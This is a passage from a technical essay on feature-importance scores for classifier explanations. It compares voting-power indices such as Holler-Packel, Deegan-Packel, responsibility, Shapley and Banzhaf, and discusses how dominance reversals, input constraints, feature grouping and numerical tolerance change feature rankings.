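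Dominance reversals also require minimal sets of different sizes, as Freixas and Kurz prove for both Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel. If all the minimal sets are the same size, replacing j with i in one of them gives a sufficient set of that size, which is also minimal because no smaller sufficient set exists. The result covers the machine with 20 parts and 20 spares, where every minimal set had 20 members.

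They extend the result to a larger class of games, which they call "flat". Each feature gets a count of the minimal sets that contain it and have at most one member, then at most two, and so on. The game is flat if, for any two features, one of them has a count at least as high as the other's at every step. The original loan decision is flat. Credit's counts are 1 and 1, and Age's are 0 and 1, so Holler-Packel can tie the two features but cannot rank Age higher. In the home-loan example, Home's counts are 1 and 1 and Job's are 0 and 3. Home has the higher count at the first step and Job at the second, so the guarantee does not apply.

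This check is quick for anyone who has already listed the sets. The simpler condition, that all minimal coalitions are the same size, rarely holds. Freixas and Kurz report that only 20,079 of about 993 million different weighted votes among nine voters meet it. Many of the other votes also have no reversals, so reversals are not necessarily common.

### Responsibility can tie but not reverse

The responsibility score also never reverses dominance, although it uses only minimal sets. Suppose i dominates j, and let S be the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains j. If S also contains i, then i scores at least 1/|S|, which is j's score. If it doesn't, put i in j's place. The new set is sufficient and has the same size, so it contains a minimal sufficient set with at most |S| members. That minimal set must include i, because without i it would consist only of members of S other than j,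 and those are not sufficient. So i again scores at least 1/|S|. (If j is in no minimal set, its score is 0 and there is nothing to prove.)

Shrinking a set is not a problem here, because a smaller set can only raise i's score. But a stronger feature can still tie with a weaker one. In the linear model, the features with weights 35 and 20 both score 1/2 because both are in {1, 2}, although the first strictly dominates the second. In the home-loan example, Job ties with each reference for the same reason.

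Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless give an example in which they find the responsibility score unsatisfactory. The minimal sufficient sets are {1, 8} and the ten sets that combine feature 2 with two of features 3 to 7. (Their printed list has {2, 5, 6} twice, and the last entry should be {2, 6, 7}.) Feature 1 gets a responsibility of 1/2 and feature 2 gets 1/3. Létoffé and colleagues consider it apparent that feature 2 should rank higher, because it is in ten sets and feature 1 is in only one.

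Neither feature dominates the other. {1, 8} is sufficient and {2, 8} is not, while {2, 3, 4} is sufficient and {1, 3, 4} is not. The disagreement is about whether one small set outweighs ten slightly larger ones. The other scores support Létoffé and colleagues:

| Feature | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility | Shapley, sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/21 |
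| 2 | 10 | 10/3 | 1/3 | 5/14 |

However, the number of sets feature 2 must be in before it overtakes feature 1 differs between these scores. If feature 2 has only three possible partners, it is in three sets of three. Its Deegan-Packel score is then 1, twice that of feature 1, but in the sufficiency game the two features tie at 7/30. If feature 2 has only two partners, it is in a single set of three, and feature 1 scores higher on both.

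The complaint is reasonable if the goal is to measure a feature's overall contribution. Responsibility would still rank feature 1 above feature 2 if feature 2 were in a thousand sets of three, which seems extreme. But the score correctly reflects that feature 1 needs only one partner to guarantee the prediction, while feature 2 needs two. This ranking is debatable, whereas ranking Job above Home is not.

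### Can another weighting prevent reversals?

Deegan-Packel gives a set of two half the weight of a set of one. Giving sets of two even less weight would put Home ahead of Job, but only until the lender accepted more references. Suppose a set of one has weight w(1) and a set of two has weight w(2). With k references, Home scores w(1) and Job scores k × w(2), so if w(2) is positive, Job scores higher once k is large enough. Therefore, no weighted sum of minimal sets can respect dominance in every problem if the weights are positive and depend only on the sizes of the sets.

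But the weights can also depend on the number of features. Bienvenu and colleagues' size-first weight does, and it makes one small set outweigh any number of larger ones. An argument that Freixas and Kurz use for flat games shows that this score never reverses dominance. Suppose i strictly dominates j. Each feature has a list, ordered by size, of the groups of partners with which it forms a minimal set without the other. At the first size where the lists differ, i must have all of j's groups and at least one more. If i did not form a minimal set with one of j's groups, i would already have a smaller group within it. Since the lists agree at smaller sizes, j would have that smaller group too, so j's own set would not be minimal, which is a contradiction. So i has more sets at the first size where the lists differ, and the size-first weight ranks it higher.

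This score can be computed from the minimal sets alone, and unlike responsibility, it never ties two features when one strictly dominates the other. However, it always puts the size of the sets before their number, so it ranks feature 1 above feature 2 in the example with ten sets of three, as responsibility does.

Freixas and Kurz study a different repair. They wanted an index that would divide a public good more evenly than Banzhaf's but still satisfy local monotonicity. They take a weighted average of a voter's raw Banzhaf and Holler-Packel counts and ask how much weight the Banzhaf count needs to rule out reversals.

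One of their examples gives a lower limit. Of n voters, one has weight 2 and the rest have weight 1, and two votes pass a motion. The strong voter can win alone, and any two of the others can win together. The raw counts are:

| Voter | Banzhaf | Holler-Packel |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 2 | n | 1 |
| Weight 1 | n − 2 | n − 2 |

The strong voter leads by 2 on the first count and trails by n − 3 on the second. If Banzhaf's share is α, the strong voter stays level or ahead only if 2α ≥ (n − 3)(1 − α), which means

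α ≥ (n − 3)/(n − 1).

In the home-loan example, which has five features, the Banzhaf count needs at least half the weight in a mixture with the Holler-Packel count to keep Home from scoring below Job. The Banzhaf counts are 9 for Home and 7 for Job, and the Holler-Packel counts are 1 and 3, so an equal mixture gives both features 5.

Freixas and Kurz pair the Deegan-Packel score with a different index, the Johnston index, which divides the credit for each winning coalition equally among its critical members, whether or not the coalition is minimal. The table shows the smallest shares that prevent reversals in every weighted vote of a given size.

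| Voters | Banzhaf share, mixed with Holler-Packel | Johnston share, mixed with Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 6 | 3/5 | 1/4 |
| 7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 5/7 | 2/5 |
| 9 | 3/4 | at least 0.44 |
| 10 | 7/9 | at least 1/2 |

Deegan-Packel needs less correction, at least in small votes. But both shares approach 1 as the number of voters grows, so no fixed mixture works for every number of voters. Freixas and Kurz used an optimisation program to confirm the formula for Holler-Packel up to ten voters. They conjecture that it is also exact for more voters, but have proved only that the share cannot be lower than the formula gives.

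This repair is of little use for feature attribution. With 50 features, the Banzhaf value's share of the mixture would have to be at least 47/49, or about 96%. Computing the mixture would also require all the sufficient sets, because the Banzhaf value depends on them, so it would lose the main practical advantage of using minimal sets alone.

### Pathology or property?

Voting theorists have argued for decades about whether such reversals are faults. Felsenthal and Machover wrote in 1995 that a heavier voter can contribute at least as much to passing a resolution as a lighter one. In a 1998 book, they called measures that violate local monotonicity "pathological" and unfit to measure power. In *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, Braham and Steffen (2002) recall a comparison by Brian Barry, whose objection had prompted Holler's theory of public goods. Barry compared such a measure to a thermometer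 that shows no rise in a flame, which we would take as evidence of a broken thermometer rather than a surprising fact about heat.

Holler and Napel (2003), in *Local Monotonicity of Power*, reply that local monotonicity is a property that some voting situations have and others lack, and that theorists should not impose it as an axiom. If an index always satisfies it, the designers of a voting system can't use that index to detect when a voter with more votes has less power. They and other defenders of the index also point out that people devised power indices because voting weights are a poor guide to power, so it would be odd to judge an index by how well it follows the weights.

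That last point does not apply to dominance, which does not depend on weights. If we replace the weights 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 with any others that produce the same winning coalitions, the second voter can still take the third's place in every one of them. The argument about warnings is stronger, but it requires the index to detect something real.

Holler discusses an example from Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees in which five people live by a lake. The lake becomes polluted if the first person pollutes it, or if at least three of the other four do. The first person is in one minimal sufficient set and each of the others is in three, so the Holler-Packel count assigns the first person the smallest share of the causation. Braham and van Hees object that this person can do anything the others can do, and can do it alone. Holler replies that we may have asked the wrong question. If we ask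 who can keep the lake clean, the first person is in six minimal sets and each of the others is in three, so the first person ranks highest, as expected.

He also links reversals to defects in a voting rule. Some rules let two separate coalitions both win, and others let a coalition and its opponents both fail. He conjectured in 2011 that a rule with neither defect and fewer than six voters would have no reversals, and he left open what happens with six or more. Calculations by Freixas and Kurz confirm the conjecture but also include a reversal with six voters. The weights are 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and seven votes pass a motion. The voter with weight 4 is in three minimal winning coalitions, while each voter with weight 3 is in four. Deegan-Packel also ranks the voter with weight 4 lower, at 5/4 against 3/2. A defect in the rule can't explain this reversal, because a group can block a motion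 exactly when it can pass one. For the same reason, asking which groups can block a motion gives the same minimal sets and the same ranking, so the reversal doesn't come from asking the wrong question either.

In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover attributes much of the dispute to confusing power as influence over the outcome with power as a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. Influence needs no bargaining, and the vote can be secret. Each voter supports or opposes a bill on its merits, and a coalition is just the group who happened to vote the same way. The natural measure of influence is then the chance of being decisive, which is the Banzhaf value. When there is a prize to divide, the winners must bargain over it and have Riker's motive for expelling surplus members. In Machover's view, such bargaining is the only possible reason to give minimal coalitions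 a special status.

The Holler-Packel story leaves voters nothing to bargain about, since a public good doesn't have to be divided. Machover finds the story incoherent. Suppose four voters have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, and four votes are needed to win. If the first three form a coalition, it contains two minimal winning coalitions, the first voter with either the second or the third. The story doesn't determine which pair should enjoy the good. Machover says that if the story were convincing, he would have to accept the odd rankings and explain why intuition goes wrong. He considers the poor story and the odd rankings together decisive against the index.

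Several defenders of the Holler-Packel index concede part of this. In *Monotonicity of Power and Power Measures*, Holler and Napel call local monotonicity "an understandable concern" when votes are independent and the rule consists only of weights and a threshold, but add that few real institutions fit that description. Kurz would not exclude the index over its reversals and partly agrees that they are a feature rather than a defect, but has seen no convincing explanation of what they detect.

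Braham and Steffen argue that local monotonicity lacks a convincing justification as a general postulate, because a voter with many votes may have few likely allies and so have little power in practice. But they think the intuition behind it is essentially correct if a voter's resources include likely allies as well as votes.

### Features do not bargain

The best reasons for accepting reversals in politics depend on how voters choose partners. Holler describes a parliament in which four parties have 45, 20, 20 and 15 seats, and 51 votes are needed. If the two parties with 20 seats look for a third, they may prefer the smallest party to the largest. All three parties are critical in a coalition with the smallest, but if the two joined the largest, either could leave and the coalition would still win, so both would lose their bargaining power. An index that gives a small party more power than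 a large one may therefore be describing something real.

Features have no such preferences. Holding Home fixed makes Job superfluous, but Job has no interests to protect and cannot look for a weaker partner. Holler and Napel also mention that parties with similar ideologies are more likely to join forces. The closest counterpart for features would be values that often occur together. But sufficiency does not depend on how common a combination is, so these likelihoods do not affect Holler-Packel or Deegan-Packel scores. The setting for features is close to the one in which Holler and Napel find the concern understandable, where the rule is fixed and there are no negotiations or alliances.

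Machover's idea of influence therefore applies to features much better than the idea of a prize does, but it doesn't fully settle which score to use. The Banzhaf value is the probability that a voter is decisive when every other voter is equally likely to vote either way. For features, that means holding each of the others fixed with probability 1/2, which is not how anyone explains predictions. The Shapley value assumes random orders, which are no more realistic. But the case against reversals doesn't depend on either assumption, because a feature that dominates another is critical in at least as many sets of each size.

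Even when features do not bargain, one can still hold that a proper explanation has no superfluous members, and this is a reason to show people only the minimal sets. But the feature in the most explanations is not necessarily the strongest. Job is in three of the four explanations for the home loan because it always needs a reference. Its Holler-Packel share of 3/4 correctly measures the fraction of explanations that include it, but an applicant who could keep only one of her five qualifications should still keep the home.

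This also suggests an answer to Kurz's question about what a reversal detects. It shows that the weaker feature has many interchangeable partners. That can be worth knowing, but the scores alone don't reveal it. Job can score high because it is strong or merely because it has many possible partners, and the only way to tell which is to examine the sets themselves or check for dominance.

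## Does the ranking depend on how the problem is set up?

The reversals in the previous section came from the formulas, while the sets stayed the same. But the sets themselves depend on several earlier choices. The analyst must choose between sufficient and contrastive sets, and decide which inputs are possible and what counts as one feature. If the model returns numbers, the analyst must also decide how large a change in the output matters. Each choice can reorder the features, even for the same model and instance.

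### Ways to keep the prediction, or ways to change it

Each family of sets determines the other by hitting-set duality, but the two can still rank features differently, as they do for the earlier four-feature classifier from Létoffé and colleagues, x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄)). With all features on, its minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and its minimal contrastive sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. The table extends the comparison to the other scores.

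| Score | Sets | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 3 and 4 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, share | sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holler-Packel, share | contrastive | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Deegan-Packel, normalised | sufficient | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Deegan-Packel, normalised | contrastive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Responsibility | sufficient | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility | contrastive | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
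| Shapley, sufficiency game | either | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf, sufficiency game | either | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

(The responsibility rows follow the definition. Létoffé and colleagues print the same scores divided by the number of sets.)

With contrastive sets, Holler-Packel ranks feature 2 first, even though turning off feature 1 alone changes the output, while turning off feature 2 changes it only if feature 3 or 4 is also turned off. Feature 2 ranks higher because it belongs to two sets, one with feature 3 and one with feature 4, whereas feature 1 belongs only to a set by itself.

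This is a misranking, because feature 1 strictly dominates feature 2 whichever family of sets we count. If one feature can replace another in every sufficient set, it can also do so in every set whose change can alter the prediction.

In other cases the contrastive sets give the better ranking. The applicant with a home, a job and three references would lose the loan only if she lost her home and either her job or all three references. The minimal contrastive sets are therefore {Home, Job} and {Home, Landlord, Employer, Bank}. Their raw Deegan-Packel scores are 3/4 for Home, 1/2 for Job and 1/4 for each reference, so Job no longer outranks Home. For the linear classifier with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15, the contrastive sets give raw Deegan-Packel scores that follow the order of the weights: 2 for the feature with weight 35, 3/2 for the one with weight 20 and 7/6 for each of the others.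 Either family of sets can reverse a ranking that the other gets right.

Switching families can also create ties. For the rejected word "accc" from *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, the Holler-Packel share gave the first letter twice the score of the second or the fourth. Counting the contrastive sets, {1} and {2, 4}, gives all three letters the same score.

The sufficiency game's Banzhaf values, like its Shapley values, are the same for both families. Each case in which a feature is critical in one family has a counterpart in the other. In the four-feature classifier, adding feature 2 to {1, 3} makes that set sufficient, so changing feature 4 alone cannot alter the prediction, but changing features 2 and 4 together can. Adding feature 2 to {4} therefore makes that set contrastive. The Banzhaf value weights all such cases equally, so the totals match.

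### The original degree of responsibility

The contrastive version of the responsibility score is the one that matches Chockler and Halpern's original measure. They define a voter's or event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that voter or event alone.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Each supporter's vote would become decisive only if five other supporters switched, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

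The version based on sufficient sets gives 1/6 in both elections, because guaranteeing a win always takes six votes. It measures how many votes must stay in place. The original measures how many must change, so it is the version to use for finding out whether a single voter could have prevented the result. Anyone reporting a responsibility score should therefore state which family of sets it uses.

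### How many changes alter the prediction?

A set of features can be contrastive even if only one combination of new values changes the prediction. Such a set therefore counts the same in all the scores above as a set for which many combinations change the prediction.

*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that has three features. Features 1 and 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and feature 2 can be 0 or 1. The instance is (2, 1, 2), with class 1. Any two features are sufficient and none is sufficient alone, so the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The minimal contrastive sets are the same three pairs. All three features therefore tie on every score in the table above, whichever family we use.

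The feature pairs differ in how many counterexamples they produce. A counterexample is an input that differs from the instance on exactly the two features in the pair and belongs to another class.

| Contrastive set | Counterexamples | Number | Credit per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

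The score that Huang and colleagues propose, AxFi, measures how well a feature excludes such counterexamples. Fixing feature 1 excludes the five that require it to change. Write c for the number of minimal contrastive sets and w(Y) for the number of counterexamples that belong to the set Y. A set of fixed features S is then worth

v(S) = (1/c) × Σ w(Y), summed over all minimal contrastive sets Y that share a feature with S.

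AxFi is the Shapley value of this game. When we fix the features in random order, the first member of Y to arrive excludes all of Y's counterexamples, and later members add nothing for that set. Each member is equally likely to come first, so the members split w(Y) equally:

AxFi(i) = (1/c) × Σ w(Y)/|Y|, summed over all minimal contrastive sets Y that contain i.

Feature 1 gets (1/2 + 2)/3 = 5/6, feature 2 gets (1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2, and feature 3 gets (2 + 1)/3 = 1. If every weight is 1, AxFi becomes the normalised Deegan-Packel score on contrastive sets. Huang and colleagues also define a Banzhaf version, which replaces |Y| with 2^(|Y|−1). It differs only if some sets have three or more members.

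The extra detail makes the score depend on how the values are coded. This classifier never distinguishes x₃ = 0 from x₃ = 1. If we merge those two values, the model makes the same decisions, but the counts fall from 1, 4 and 2 to 1, 2 and 1, and feature 3 no longer ranks above feature 1 because they tie at 1/2. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the share of inputs that are counterexamples instead of the number. With shares, this particular merger doesn't change the order.

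AxFi can also rank a feature below one that it dominates. In an example from a proof by Huang and colleagues, the minimal contrastive sets are {1}, with one counterexample, and {2, 3}, with five. Changing feature 1 alone can alter the prediction, and feature 1 belongs to every minimal sufficient set, yet it scores 1/2 while feature 2 scores 5/4. The ranking makes sense as a count of excluded counterexamples, but it would mislead someone who reads it as a ranking of strength.

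Huang and colleagues compared AxFi with the Deegan-Packel score on sufficient sets. They explained 50 predictions for each of ten datasets and measured agreement by rank-biased overlap, with the same settings as in the comparison of SHAP with nuSHAP, where identical rankings score about 0.97. The mean overlap ranged from 0.08 on a wine dataset to 0.79 on Qt, a software-defect dataset. By contrast, the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi had mean overlaps of at least 0.83 on every dataset. On two datasets, the Deegan-Packel rankings were closer to SHAP's absolute scores than to AxFi. The comparison changes both the family of sets and the weights, so it cannot show which causes the disagreement.

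A user who wants to change a decision may need something stronger than a contrastive set. Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) look for changes that guarantee a different prediction, and for the features that must stay as they are for the guarantee to hold. For example, the applicant with a guarantor but no steady job or collateral faces a lender that requires either collateral or both a job and a guarantor. Getting collateral would guarantee her the loan whatever else changed, while getting a job would guarantee it only if she kept her guarantor. The guarantor is irrelevant to the refusal and gets 0 on every score built from sufficient or contrastive sets, but she needs it to get the loan by finding a job.

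### Which inputs are possible?

Ruling out combinations of values that never occur can change the minimal sufficient sets. If only people over 20 can apply for education loans, every possible applicant for one passes the first lender's age test, so {Purpose} is sufficient alone. For the successful applicant, the minimal sufficient sets change from {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank} to {Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. Age's raw Deegan-Packel score drops from 1/2 to 0, and Purpose's rises from 1/2 to 1, the same as Credit's.

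The lender's rule still contains the age test, but age scores 0 because another rule now stops younger people from applying. That score is right for someone who asks what settled the decision among the people who could apply, but it hides age discrimination from someone looking for it.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives an example in which the top feature falls to the bottom of the ranking. A company's classifier shortlists students by the courses they took. It accepts students who took Knowledge Representation and either Logic or Probability. It also accepts students who took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but not Logic. One student took everything except Logic. Without constraints, Probability is in both of her minimal sufficient sets.

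However, the university requires every student to take Probability or Logic. Artificial Intelligence requires Probability, and Knowledge Representation requires Artificial Intelligence or Logic. Under these rules, taking Knowledge Representation is sufficient on its own, and so is taking Artificial Intelligence without Logic. The scores in the table come from applying the formulas to Gorji and Rubin's sets.

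| Course | Holler-Packel: without rules | with rules | Deegan-Packel, raw: without rules | with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (taken) | 2 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Knowledge Representation (taken) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Artificial Intelligence (taken) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Logic (not taken) | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Probability loses its credit to courses that require it, directly or indirectly.

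Constraints can also give credit to features that the model never uses. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* contains a general example that we can put in terms of exams. A model admits students based only on whether they have a pass mark on their record. A student gets the pass mark by passing at least five of ten tests, and our student passed all ten. The set {pass mark} is sufficient for admission, and so is each of the 252 sets of five tests. Each test is in 126 of those sets. The pass mark therefore gets a Holler-Packel score of 1, while each test gets 126. Their raw Deegan-Packel scores are 1 and 25.2. In the sufficiency game, however, the pass mark ranks above the tests, with a Shapley value of 5/11 compared with 3/55 for each test.

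*Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* proposes comparing the possible inputs that each explanation covers. {Pass mark} covers everyone who passed, which includes everyone covered by any of the 252 five-test explanations, so those are discarded. Only the pass mark then has a score above 0. This remedy makes explanations harder to compute, and it can leave two explanations that cover the same inputs. One variant keeps just one of them, chosen arbitrarily. If we computed scores from that variant, a feature could get a high score or 0 depending on the choice.

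The constraints can come from an expert or from data. *ReasonX* (2026), an explanation tool based on decision trees, lets users state their background knowledge as linear constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, learn rules from the training data instead, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". Their rules held for about 99% of test cases on average. For boosted trees on the adult income dataset, the rules shrank the smallest sufficient set from an average of 5.0 features to 2.8, but enlarged the smallest contrastive set from an average of 1.1 to 2.1.

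The effects are opposite because ruling out inputs removes potential counterexamples, which makes the prediction easier to guarantee and harder to change. Constraints can therefore raise a prediction's highest responsibility score on sufficient sets but never lower it, and the reverse is true on contrastive sets.

Yu and colleagues also show that the new explanations can be strange. In their example, adapted here to loans, a lender accepts anyone with at least two of a guarantor, a job and collateral. The applicant has a guarantor and a job but no collateral. Suppose people without collateral can apply only if they have both of the others. Her lack of collateral then guarantees acceptance, and its score rises from 0 to a tie for first place. Yu and colleagues' method can report which rules an explanation relies on, so the applicant could at least see that this one relies on the rule about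 who can apply.

A program that checks sufficiency against a table of inputs imposes an extreme constraint of this kind, because it treats every input missing from the table as impossible. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* points out that the resulting explanations can contradict each other. Suppose "milks its young" explains why a mouse is a mammal and "lays eggs" explains why an eagle is not. Both explanations pass the check if the table omits the platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs.

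### What counts as one feature?

Suppose the lender's software stores Age and Purpose as a single feature called Profile. The minimal sufficient sets for the successful applicant are then {Profile}, {Credit} and {Bank}, and Profile ties with Credit on every score. The table compares Profile's score with the combined scores of Age and Purpose before the merger.

| Score | Age plus Purpose, before | Profile, after | Credit, before | Credit, after |
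|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel, count | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel, raw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley, sufficiency game | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf, sufficiency game | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The merger halves the combined Holler-Packel score and doubles the combined Shapley value. Biradar and colleagues' contraction axiom for responsibility requires the total to stay the same in a case like this one. The Banzhaf value of two merged players always equals the sum of their separate values, a more general property that game theorists call 2-efficiency. Credit's Banzhaf value still falls, because Credit was critical when only one of Age and Purpose was fixed, and after the merger they can only be fixed together.

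Grouping can also remove a reversal. In the home-loan example, Job outranked Home on the Deegan-Packel score because the applicant had three separate references. If the form instead has one entry for all references, the minimal sufficient sets are {Home} and {Job, Reference}. Home then scores 1 and Job scores 1/2, so Home ranks first.

Many programs split a feature such as race or month into a separate yes/no entry for each possible value, often without anyone thinking of this as a choice. This is how "Asian" came to rank first for a Compas defendant whose record already described him as African American. If race were a single feature, the "Asian" entry would have no score of its own. Gorji and Rubin treat such entries as a source of constraints, since exactly one of the twelve month entries must be "yes". This constraint rules out impossible records, but month still gets twelve scores where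 most people would expect one.

Image features are usually pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that pixel-level explanations leave a gap between the human and the machine. Larger units such as concepts are easier to understand, but they hide differences within a unit. For example, Profile's score cannot show whether the lender uses age. A reasonable rule is to merge entries that describe one fact, such as the twelve months, and keep separate anything a user might want to ask about on its own.

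### How close does a numerical output have to be?

A regression model can return a slightly different number for almost every input, so requiring an exact match would often make nearly every feature necessary. Létoffé and colleagues avoid this by allowing a tolerance δ, but setting δ to 1/2 made the two features of their small regression tree tie.

Changing the tolerance δ can also reverse a ranking. For example, a model adds 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 points for five on/off features, so its output is 100 when all five are on. A set of these features is sufficient if turning off all the others would lower that output by no more than δ. The table gives the scores for the features worth 35, 20 and 15 points, in that order.

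| Tolerance | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel, raw | Shapley, sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4, 3, 2 | 5/4, 1, 7/12 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/12 |
| 35 | 6, 4, 4 | 2, 5/4, 5/4 | 2/5, 3/20, 3/20 |
| 49 | 4, 2, 3 | 3/2, 3/4, 11/12 | 9/20, 1/5, 7/60 |

With a tolerance of 30, both counting scores rank the 20-point feature above the 15-point ones. At 35 the four weaker features tie, which is correct because they are then interchangeable. At 49 the sufficient sets are the same as those of the earlier linear classifier, and both scores rank the 20-point feature below the 15-point ones. The Shapley value also changes with the tolerance but never ranks the 20-point feature below them.

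The right tolerance depends on what the user would regard as a different answer, so no setting is neutral. Huang and colleagues used a tolerance of 1.5 for both of their regression datasets, one on cars' fuel economy and the other on Boston house prices. In the datasets' usual units, that is 1.5 miles per gallon and 1,500 dollars. A driver or a house buyer could easily want a different tolerance, and might then get a different ranking from the same model.
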